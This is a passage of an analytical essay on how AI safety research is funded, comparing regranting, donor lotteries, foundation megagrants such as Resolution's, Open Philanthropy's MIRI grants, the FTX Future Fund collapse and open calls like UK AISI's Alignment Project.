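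A bigger problem is that investors earn a return on a company even if somebody else would have funded it, but donors should care about what their grant changed. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that same fall, and Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway. On Manifund's figures, the $7.6 million covers the $5.2 million only if there was at least a 68% chance that Timaeus would have failed without the regrant. Richardson's estimate is below 50%. Hoogland gives the regrant more credit and is "pretty sure" that the public support from regrantors played a significant role in winning later grants. Starting earlier was also valuable in itself, but the size of the Resolution grant doesn't measure that value.

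The same calculation would value SFF's $455,000 at about $24 million, three times the value of Manifund's grant. If this is evidence that regranting works, it is even stronger evidence for SFF's slower process.

Later funding also reflects other funders' opinions. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is evidence that the staff of one large foundation thought highly of the combined team, but not that developmental interpretability has made any AI system safer. In a field where a few funders read the same papers and talk to the same people, an early grant can attract later ones partly because it was public. If a program is judged by later grants, the people running it will do best by predicting what the large foundation will like, but regranting is most useful for research the foundation would miss.

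Manifund also chose the example after seeing how it turned out. It writes that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", since most of the value in this kind of giving comes from a few big hits. One grant worth more than the whole budget would justify what Manifund has already spent, as long as the other grants did no serious harm. But it is weaker evidence about future grants, because with enough small grants some recipient will probably do very well by luck. A fair test would also assess the many other grants on Manifund's dashboard, including $20,000 for a YouTube channel about progress studies.

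Manifund's other favorite grants show the same strengths and problems. In July 2023 regrantors gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, and it later built interpretability tools that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. Regrantors also gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, in its first year. But Apollo already had $2 million from other funders, and Manifund finds this case less exciting.

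Richardson also describes grants that seemed a poor fit for regranting. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his budget for a publication at his own center. Richardson thinks the money was reasonably spent but says a donor could have given it directly to the center. Hendrycks disputed his grant's inclusion, partly because the publication was only weeks old. Another regrantor gave $200,000 for a confidential AI benchmark, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might help developers make models more capable. Each grant was large, came from a single busy regrantor, and went to an established organization.

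Manifund could test its program more convincingly by asking outside experts to rate the results of all its 2023 regrants, mixed with grants of similar size that another fund made that year. The experts would have their own biases about research agendas, but they would see the failed projects as well as the successful ones.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and donor lotteries

Many smaller donors would rather choose a fund than choose evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund pools their money and has a small group of managers choose the grants. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes a process that combines independent votes with a discussion to reach consensus. The independent votes record each manager's view before the others can influence it. The need for consensus makes it harder to fund a project with one strong supporter, because that manager has to persuade colleagues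 rather than draw on a budget of their own.

The fund has mainly supported individuals and small projects. Between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 each. The average SFF recommendation in 2025 was about ten times that size. The managers accepted half of the applications they fully considered, and the median applicant heard back in 29 days. A reply within a month could help a researcher between jobs more than a somewhat better decision after five months.

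The fund, which EA Funds is now replacing, planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If the fund's managers work more through shared platforms, donors will see more of their reasoning, but applicants will have one fewer place to apply for funding.

A donor lottery solves a different problem, which is that someone with $5,000 to give can't sensibly spend 50 hours choosing a project. Suppose 20 such donors pool their money and pick one of themselves at random to direct all $100,000. Each donor still directs $5,000 on average, because each has a 1 in 20 chance of directing $100,000. But only the winner has to do the research, so the group spends 50 hours instead of 1,000.

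Over many lottery draws, each view of alignment would receive money roughly in proportion to what its supporters put in, but a single draw could send everything to one agenda. The lottery saves time, but the winner might still choose badly or pass the money to an existing fund. Donors who want less responsibility can use an ordinary pooled fund, though they give up any say over which agenda their money supports. One such fund at Longview received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, about $700 each.

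### How independent are the evaluators?

The main attraction of donor-driven funding is that a rejected applicant can look for another evaluator who sees the problem differently. How much this helps depends on how many different evaluators there are. Mowshowitz worked on SFF's 2025 and 2026 rounds and agreed to evaluate for Lightcone Commons, a new platform. The platform also lists Soares, from SFF's 2025 Main track, and Caleb Parikh, who heads the Long-Term Future Fund and manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which also planned to contribute about $2 million. An applicant these three dislike has fewer second chances than the number of funds suggests.

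The networks behind the funds have long been narrow. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Mowshowitz observed that most of the money in an earlier SFF round went to organizations that explicitly identified with effective altruism. SFF's Freedom and Fairness tracks were probably a useful response, since they brought in people with other concerns. But regrantors and evaluators learn about projects mostly from people they know, and this knowledge makes their early grants good. A newcomer with a strong idea and no connections may do better in an open call.

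Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid, because the people who know most about alignment tend to work for organizations that need grants. Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and also evaluates applications on it, and in 2025 SFF recommended $1.3 million for the organization he leads. Donors can see these connections, and those who know the field can judge how much to discount his advice, but the platform is also meant to attract busy people who don't know the field. The 2% fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for telling donors what they want to hear. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000.

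Because the cost of entry is low, even a very small agenda can have its own funder. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes a fund for research on making AI systems accept correction from people, a subject for which a panel drawn from the whole field might never have set aside money. Harms alone decides the awards. He gave out $27,000 in July 2026, announced another $48,000 in September, and planned to make small grants through Lightcone Commons. By rewarding finished work, he avoids predicting which projects will succeed, though researchers still need something to live on until they finish.

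Far fewer people provide the money than advise on how to spend it. Tallinn was SFF's only donor in 2025. For the first round of Lightcone Commons, Habryka listed about $24 million in tentative contributions, including $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. The same two donors funded SFF's 2026 main round, which was nearly twice the size of the whole 2025 round. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first grants too, but it will take years to learn what either round achieved.

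Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on other donors matching it, which pushes the platform to find new money. But if either man lost interest or changed his mind about alignment, many evaluators would lose their budgets together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both donors' wealth depends heavily on the AI industry, as does the money expected from employees of AI companies. If so, a crash in AI shares would shrink all these funds at once, however much their evaluators disagreed about research.

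## How foundations have split money between single organizations and the field

Donors who use SFF or Lightcone Commons can support several rival evaluators at once. Coefficient Giving gives away far more than both platforms together but relies on its own staff. Typically, only two of them decide whether a large sum goes to one organization or is spread among many.

### How Coefficient Giving decides

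Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, finds most of its grantees itself. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator usually starts by talking to a possible grantee and sending senior colleagues a short note. If they are interested, the investigator spends one to three months studying the plan, the case for it, and what the group would do with more or less money. This takes the grantee about 20 hours. The investigator then writes a longer recommendation, which the approvers discuss. Grantees who get past this stage have received their money more than 99.5% of the time.

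In 2026 Coefficient Giving cut some steps from its grant process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in all of 2025 and more than twice as much as in 2024.

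A proposal that most of the staff doubt can still get money if one investigator likes it and a colleague agrees, which makes the process more like regranting than like a panel. But investigators are unlikely to champion research they don't understand. Jake Mendel, a member of the technical safety team, described the job in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). A fellow grantmaker commented on the post that without Mendel the foundation would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the commenter knew those areas much less well. A critic who also replied to the post, after three calls with the foundation, thought it was capable of funding work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood them.

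The two commenters disagree about how well the foundation is doing, but both think that hiring one new grantmaker could lead it to fund a new agenda. If they are right, hiring decisions partly determine which agendas get money, much as ARIA's choice of Dalrymple did.

### Why a shortage of grantmakers favors large grants

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025, or about $47 million for each of its three investigators. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It says that when it hires one person fewer, that money usually goes ungranted for another year. Good candidates are scarce because the job suits people who could succeed in research, and most of them want to stay in research. Mendel was the only candidate left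 when he got his offer.

This shortage favors large grants because a $20 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $200,000 one. Suppose the small grant would do 3 units of good and take 40 hours to investigate, while the large one would do 100 units and take 200 hours. The small grant does more good per million dollars (15 units versus 5), but the large one does more per hour of staff time (0.5 units versus 0.075). A foundation should therefore start with the small grant if it is short of money and the large one if it is short of staff.

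Coefficient Giving has made most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. The shortage probably isn't the only reason, since the budget also grew and the foundation wants its strongest grantees to expand. Its staff also now spend more time identifying missing organizations and recruiting founders, even though this takes far more work per dollar than renewing grants or answering applications.

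That work can turn a small request into a large grant. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million, which led to Theorem, a startup that works on formal verification. Mendel cites Theorem's high valuation as a sign of success. The valuation shows that investors expect to make money, but it is weak evidence about whether Theorem will make AI safer.

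Regranting would ease the shortage, because each regrantor does some of the investigating. The critic of Mendel's team suggested regranting for experts who don't want to leave research. The foundation would have to accept some grants that its own staff wouldn't have made, but that is the purpose of regranting if the staff lack the relevant expertise.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at UK AISI, and its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus. Before anyone trains a very capable system, they want principled reasons to expect that it will behave safely. They plan to combine theory with experiments and automate much of the research. Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

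The grant to Resolution is worth up to $160 million, about as much as the foundation's technical team expected to give all its grantees in 2025. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. These conditions keep the foundation from giving Resolution money it can't use, but they tie the extra funding to growth rather than research results.

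Resolution says it received confirmation of the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. The base amount includes a small regranting budget for alignment research elsewhere and for infrastructure the field shares. Resolution hasn't said how large that budget is.

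Two other recent grants are less than half as large. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which did early work on control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's grant is more than double what the foundation gave it over the previous four years. The three grants total almost $300 million, nearly five times what SFF recommended in its 2026 main round.

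### One large organization or many small ones?

Resolution's main argument for being large is that different kinds of alignment research can fill each other's gaps. For example, one proposal is to have two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Game theory might show that honest debate is the best strategy for both AIs, but that doesn't help if training never leads them to it. Timaeus studies what neural networks learn during training, so its researchers might find out whether it does. Resolution argues that separate organizations might share such ideas only every six months, which would allow very few exchanges if superintelligence arrives in a few years.

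Separate groups could talk more often than that, though, and Resolution will also have people in Berkeley, London and Melbourne. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews the literature and reports that research groups seem to need about five to eight members, but that there is no conclusive evidence that growing further makes them more efficient. Many small alignment groups could reach that size. But the studies reviewed covered academic groups, mostly identified by co-authorship, and a team that runs hundreds of AI agents may work differently.

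The argument from shared costs is stronger. AI companies may refuse to give outside researchers their best models unless the researchers have good security, and one security team can protect ten projects almost as easily as one. Projects can also share the engineers who run their computing. But they don't have to belong to the same organization to share these things. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists telescopes, particle accelerators and databases among the expensive resources that advance science, and researchers from many institutions use them. A foundation could pay for a secure computing center open to several independent groups, if the AI companies were willing to trust all of them.

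Resolution also expects to raise money more easily as one organization than as a collection of small ones. That is a good reason for its founders to join forces, but it isn't evidence that they will do better research. Part of the fundraising advantage probably comes from the shortage of grantmakers, who can investigate one organization faster than ten.

Spreading the money takes more staff time. If Coefficient Giving made 100 grants of $1.6 million instead of one grant of $160 million, investigating them at 40 hours each would take 4,000 hours, or about a year's work for two people. Their salaries would be tiny compared with the grants, but the foundation already struggles to hire people to do this work. It also might not find 100 groups worth funding, because it says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

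But a large organization can make this second problem worse. Resolution acknowledges that it may recruit experienced researchers who could have founded other groups. It doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring, so a junior researcher could lose a potential supervisor and gain nothing. It hopes that close relations with other organizations will help. However, high salaries might attract mathematicians and computer scientists who would otherwise never have worked on alignment, which would benefit the whole field.

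Third, a large organization can contain real disagreement, which matters if its leaders are wrong about alignment. Resolution's leaders say openly that all their research bets could fail, and they give several research directors a lot of freedom over hiring, culture and what to study. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a member of that team writes that joining isn't an endorsement of everything else Resolution does, and expects to disagree with some of its priorities.

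This gives a funder some insurance, but less than separate organizations would. All the directors report to Irving, and if he loses confidence in one, that director can't easily keep the same team and find another funder. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, and they worry that the same could happen at Resolution. An agenda that doesn't aim for high confidence in advance, such as control, would also have to find support elsewhere.

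Independent groups can also check each other's work more freely. Someone who finds a flaw in a colleague's project may hesitate to publish it while their employer is trying to renew a nine-figure grant. Having several funders offers some protection against this pressure. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says that diverse funders help the organization stay independent and survive changes in funding. A press release is weak evidence for this, but a group with five funders has less to fear from any one of them, though it also has more applications and reports to write.

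### Do larger grants produce more?

Researchers in other fields have studied whether doubling a grant doubles what it produces. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian university researchers who won grants in 2002 from the country's natural sciences council. They fitted the equation

I = a × F^b

where I is a researcher's scientific impact, F is their funding, and a and b are constants. If b is 1, twice the money comes with twice the impact. If b is less than 1, each extra dollar is associated with less than the one before, and splitting the money among more people should produce a larger total.

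The table converts their estimates of b into the increase in impact that came with twice the funding.

| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Citations | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations of the best paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |

Most of these increases are well below 100%, which is why Fortin and Currie favor many small grants. The evidence is clearest for the number of papers in biology and ecology. For total citations, chance could explain how far each of the three figures is from 100%, so large grants could still produce as many citations per dollar as small ones.

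One comparison is between a single researcher with twice the average grant and two researchers with average grants. The better-funded researcher's best paper would earn about 58% more citations than the best paper of one researcher with an average grant, but on average 14% fewer than the better of the two researchers' best papers. Two average grants also produced 20% more highly cited papers than one grant of twice the size. Researchers' results varied so much for reasons unrelated to funding that adding a second researcher was worth more than doubling one researcher's grant.

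The best-result rule applies here too, and it probably carries over to alignment wherever funders can't tell in advance who will succeed, but the size of the advantage doesn't. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while universities normally paid the professors. A second researcher therefore cost the council much less than a second alignment team would cost a foundation, which has to pay everyone's salary. The Canadian grants were also far below $700,000 a year, the level at which an earlier analysis found that the output of NIH grantees stopped rising. Data like these can't be used to estimate the returns on a $160 million grant.

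Another weakness of the study was that it missed some of the researchers' other income. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) used the funding records of all researchers in Québec over 15 years and reached the conclusion in its title. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed the wider literature and found many studies in which returns leveled off or fell as grants grew, and more published arguments for spreading money out than for concentrating it. But they wrote in Research Professional News that the results weren't clear-cut and that many of the studies had flaws.

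This literature gives alignment funders a reason to ask what the last $50 million of a very large grant will buy, though it doesn't show that the first $50 million was a mistake.

### Long grants that tolerate failure

Supporters of large grants also say that researchers need time to attempt something difficult. The best-known evidence is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. HHMI funded people instead of projects, let them change direction, and tolerated early failure. NIH expected specific results, reviewed them sooner, and was less forgiving at renewal.

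The economists weighted the NIH group so that its scientists' earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and more of their work explored new subjects. They also had more papers that did unusually badly, as one would expect if they took more risks.

HHMI didn't choose scientists at random, and weighting can't correct for promise that its selectors saw but that didn't appear in publication records. Its scientists also received generous funding and a prestigious title. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from patience alone.

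The HHMI program also isn't evidence for large organizations, because its scientists stayed in laboratories at many different universities. A foundation that wanted to copy it could give long, flexible grants to fifty small teams. Alignment funders would have two difficulties with this. First, someone who expects transformative AI within a few years won't want to wait five years for a first serious review, and the new grants to Redwood and Epoch cover only two and three years. Second, a patient funder must eventually tell a good researcher who has been unlucky from one who isn't making progress. HHMI could look at which discoveries other scientists had built on, but alignment funders may still be arguing about what counts as progress.

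### Four grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are the best-documented case of a foundation funding an alignment group that its advisers disagreed about. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent work on agent foundations. MIRI chose five results it considered especially good. One Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the foundation's staff and advisers then met for a day.

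Most reviewers were unimpressed. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' opinion by comparing the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. But one paper's outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it, and reviewers disagreed sharply about another paper. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, Coefficient Giving is planning for a scenario close to that one.

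MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But any group with an unusual agenda could make the same argument, and a funder who always accepted it could never turn such a group down.

The staff considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. They thought they could justify any amount from nothing to that figure, and settled on $500,000 to show that they saw substantial value in MIRI without fully endorsing it. Their reasons included doubts about their own assessment, MIRI's early role in drawing attention to alignment, and the benefit of having people in the field who expected standard approaches to fail. MIRI later received three more grants.

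| Year | Amount | Period | How the foundation set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff chose a figure that would signal their opinion |
| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | Staff aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | A committee averaged its members' votes |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | A committee averaged its members' votes |

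The 2017 increase was largely due to one respected machine learning researcher, who wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy was still skeptical on the balance of its advisers' opinions, but now had better grounds for thinking that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable. The review worked somewhat like a golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer get a proposal funded, except that the staff first considered who had written it and how it fitted with what they already knew.

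For the last two grants, the foundation used a small committee of staff and outside advisers. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that each member divided a fixed budget among several organizations, and the foundation averaged the results. Unlike averaging scores, this method always lets a lone supporter move some money. Suppose five members each have $10 million to divide, and one gives MIRI $5 million while the others give it nothing. The average is $1 million, whereas a majority vote would give MIRI nothing. But the grant is only a fifth of what the supporter thought useful, which could be too little for a project that needs a critical mass of people.

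The 2020 grant and the money remaining from 2019 gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at about 60% of its expected budget. This was more than three times the $1.25 million a year that the 2017 grant had provided. Yet Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as it had before, so the procedure and the size of the available budget probably mattered a good deal in setting the amount. The foundation admitted it was very uncertain how to set such amounts, and that donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. It ended the committee in February 2022.

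MIRI later had to seek other funders. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million, including SFF's contribution, of the $6 million it wanted. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving, so his gift gave MIRI a second way to get money from the same fortune.

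### When a funder disappears

The FTX Future Fund chose grants in several ways, but they all depended on the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund launched in February 2022 and within about four months had made 262 grants and investments worth some $132 million, including $20 million for AI projects. Its staff chose some of them, more than 100 regrantors had budgets to recommend others, and an open call attracted over 1,700 applications. A researcher whom the staff overlooked could still find a supporter among the regrantors.

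That variety did not help when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned, writing in a letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." Groups that already had their money also faced claims from the bankruptcy. BERI, a nonprofit that supports academic research on existential risk, returned everything it had received from FTX.

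Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative, but more groups now needed its help, and its donors' wealth had shrunk because shares in Meta, the company Moskovitz co-founded, had fallen. It paused most new commitments in this area while its staff ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first million dollars might do much more good than the second. Open Philanthropy concluded that about 40% of its spending would easily clear its new bar for funding, and that another 30% would clear it only under certain conditions, such as not taking much time to investigate.

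Having a second large funder still helped, since Open Philanthropy expected its own spending to hold steady or grow in the following years. But a second funder offers less protection if both lose money at the same time, which is also a risk for today's donors with money in AI companies.

Solvent donors can also change their minds. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Moskovitz, later stopped funding a handful of subjects that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise. When Coefficient Giving declines to renew a grant, it often pays for one more year at the same rate, though it doesn't promise to. An organization the size of Resolution might need more than a year to replace a sole funder. Coefficient Giving could reduce this risk by paying a year's costs in advance as a reserve, or by making part of a later payment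 conditional on the organization finding other donors. The second option would also show whether anyone else believes in the work, but it would take some of the researchers' time.

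## How open calls for alignment research have worked

Foundation staff mostly fund people they already know or have sought out. In an open call, a mathematician unknown to grantmakers can apply using the same form as an established alignment group. The best-documented example in the field is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies.

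### Two stages and five criteria

Applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project first sent an expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited them to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Experts called Research Sponsors checked whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it.

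Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a Research Sponsor. An independent panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors stayed off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias". This kept sponsors from favoring proposals they had helped to write, but it also meant the person who knew a proposal best couldn't defend it. ARPA-E's managers, by contrast, could fund a proposal because they believed in it.

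UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI invited 101 full applications and announced 60 awards in February 2026. About 7.5% of all applicants won funding, compared with 59% of those who reached the second stage. The sponsors' first reading eliminated about 700 of the 740 unsuccessful applicants, so it decided far more outcomes than the panel's review.

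UK AISI planned to finish that first reading in about a week. If every applicant had used the full word limit, the sponsors would have had nearly a million words to read. The guidance doesn't set how many people read each expression of interest. If only one person did, the studies of reviewer agreement suggest that many of the closer decisions could have gone the other way.

An application had to pass all five criteria, so a strength in one couldn't make up for a weakness in another. If reviewers have an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a proposal on each criterion, one that deserves to pass them all gets through only 59% of the time. Real mistakes probably overlap, which would raise the figure, but the rule still gives a skeptic five grounds for stopping a proposal. An agent foundations project might easily fail on actionability, because the guidance for that criterion includes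 tangible outputs and some thought about the needs of industry or regulators. But the winners included a good deal of mathematics and learning theory, so reviewers can't have applied that criterion very narrowly.

UK AISI gave rejected applicants no individual feedback, but told them they could revise their proposals for a future round. When it announced the awards, it said the next round would open that summer. It later wrote on its site for *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant programs. An open call can reach hundreds of new people, but many of them may lose interest if they can't apply again.

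The budget had grown from £15 million to £27 million by the time of the announcement, an average of about £450,000 per award. At that average, the original budget would have paid for about 33 projects and the new money for another 27. If UK AISI kept a ranking, it could later compare the two groups, much as researchers did with NIH's stimulus grants. But with about 30 projects in each group, it could reliably detect only a very large difference, of more than 0.8 standard deviations.

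### Other calls chose more of the agenda in advance

Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, ran its own call in early 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and was willing to spend more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas and marks eight as favorites, including control evaluations and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It sets a higher bar for three others: more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

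Open Philanthropy said its list of research areas was biased toward those its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank what mattered most. Still, by writing the list, it did much of the choosing between competing agendas before anyone applied. For example, it advised applicants to avoid conceptual research, whose value researchers disagree about.

The foundation initially asked applicants for just 300 words and promised to reply within two weeks. Its staff then investigated promising proposals on a rolling basis, so the call was in effect a foundation grant process open to people the staff didn't already know.

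Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, set three broad aims for its 2026 call: to understand why models learn the wrong goals, to measure and correct this, and to oversee systems more capable than people. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, a notice for the university's researchers, says the funder preferred collaborations between several laboratories and was most interested in ambitious projects costing over $1 million. Both preferences favor applicants who already have partners and staff.

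The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropies set up in 2023, chose narrower subjects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees selected from more than 100 proposals. Many of their projects test what AI systems can do in biology or cybersecurity, but Apollo Research's grant, to build monitors for scheming, is closer to alignment.

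| Call | Topics | Award size | Proposals and awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Stated priorities, but open to others | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 800 proposals, 60 awards (7.5%) |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 areas, some favored | $50,000 to $5 million | Not in the call |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Three broad aims | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | Not in the notice |
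| AI Safety Fund, second cohort | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content | About $450,000 on average | Over 100 proposals, 11 awards (about 11%) |

UK AISI gives the fullest account of how it chose proposals, but its guidance leaves out the scoring scale and how the panel combined its members' opinions. The Frontier Model Forum says only that the fund used a rigorous review process. So outsiders can't tell whether a proposal with one strong supporter among the reviewers could have won funding in either competition.

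In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, with support from Eric Schmidt, for outside research on aligning AI systems smarter than people. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, a few months after applications closed.

### How competition uses up the value of grants

Every unsuccessful applicant to these calls spent time that could have gone into research. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) analyzes this lost time with a model from economics. Each researcher has an idea of some scientific value and decides how much effort to put into a proposal. A strong proposal is easier to write about a good idea than a poor one, so a panel can use proposals to find good ideas. But the funder has no use for the proposals once it has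 chosen which research to fund.

Suppose the panel judges perfectly, and L is the value of an idea exactly at the funding line. The researcher with that idea would spend effort worth up to L to win. Everyone above the line has to write a proposal at least as strong as that researcher's. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the cost of writing a proposal of a given strength is inversely proportional to the value of the idea. A winner whose idea is worth v therefore loses effort worth

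L × (L / v)

When a funder accepts a smaller share of applicants, L rises and each winner has to spend more effort. The table shows the results of applying these formulas to their example, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1 and weak ones are the most common. Lost effort excludes whatever applicants gain by thinking their ideas through.

| Share of applicants funded | Average value of a funded project | Effort lost per funded project | Net gain |
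|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

A more selective funder gets better projects, but the effort spent on applying rises faster than the quality of the projects. At the Alignment Project's success rate of 7.5%, the lost effort equals 85% of the value of the research. If a grant also brings the winner prestige or a promotion worth 0.25, people compete harder and the loss rises to 0.96, which is more than the research is worth.

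These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from data. Real panels also make mistakes, which helps in one way, because applicants have less reason to perfect a proposal if reviewers may not notice. When Gross and Bergstrom added such mistakes to the model, the net gain still fell as the success rate dropped from 45% to 15%.

A simple calculation for the Alignment Project gives a much lower cost. Applicants to Freiraum, the German teaching program that held its lottery first, reported spending almost 11 hours on an outline about a fifth as long as UK AISI's form. Suppose an expression of interest took 20 hours and a full application another 80. The total would be

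800 × 20 + 101 × 80 = 24,080 hours

That is about 400 hours per award. At £60 an hour, the total cost is £1.4 million, or 5% of the £27 million. If both steps took three times as long, it would be 16%. Full applications from all 800 applicants would have taken 80,000 hours at the original rates and cost 18%, so the short first stage probably saved a lot of time.

The 5% is far below the model's 85% for several reasons. With £27 million for 800 applicants, the average applicant could expect £33,750, which would justify about 560 hours of work at £60 an hour. But the call was open for only six weeks, and there is limited room to improve a 1,200-word form. Researchers also value a grant at less than its full amount, since they have to spend it on the project. Finally, the Alignment Project was new, and Gross and Bergstrom's results apply mainly to long-running competitions, where applicants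 have learned how hard they must work to win.

Applicants could spend more time on proposals if such a call became annual. Gross and Bergstrom describe two failed attempts to make applying easier. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first stage in 2012, but applicants' total workload hardly fell. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications, and researchers spent more time on them. Neither was a controlled experiment, but both fit the prediction that effort depends more on the value of the grant and the chance of winning it than on the application format.

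A partial lottery can reduce the incentive to compete. So can funding every application above a fixed bar, because applicants then have to meet a standard rather than outdo each other, though this works only while the money lasts. Open Philanthropy's call came close to doing this because it had more money available for good applications. Gross and Bergstrom also suggest rewarding finished research, as Harms does with his corrigibility prizes.

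### More applications, and better-looking ones

AI tools have made proposals much easier to write. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 research funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for a British Academy fellowship to 142% for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships. The share of Marie Curie applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

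The researchers behind these figures think AI explains much of the increase but say they can't yet measure its effect. Wider eligibility can also increase applications. Applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60% for the 2027 round, and the expected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%, after the council opened the grants to people up to ten years past their PhD, instead of seven (Research POP, *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%*, 2026).

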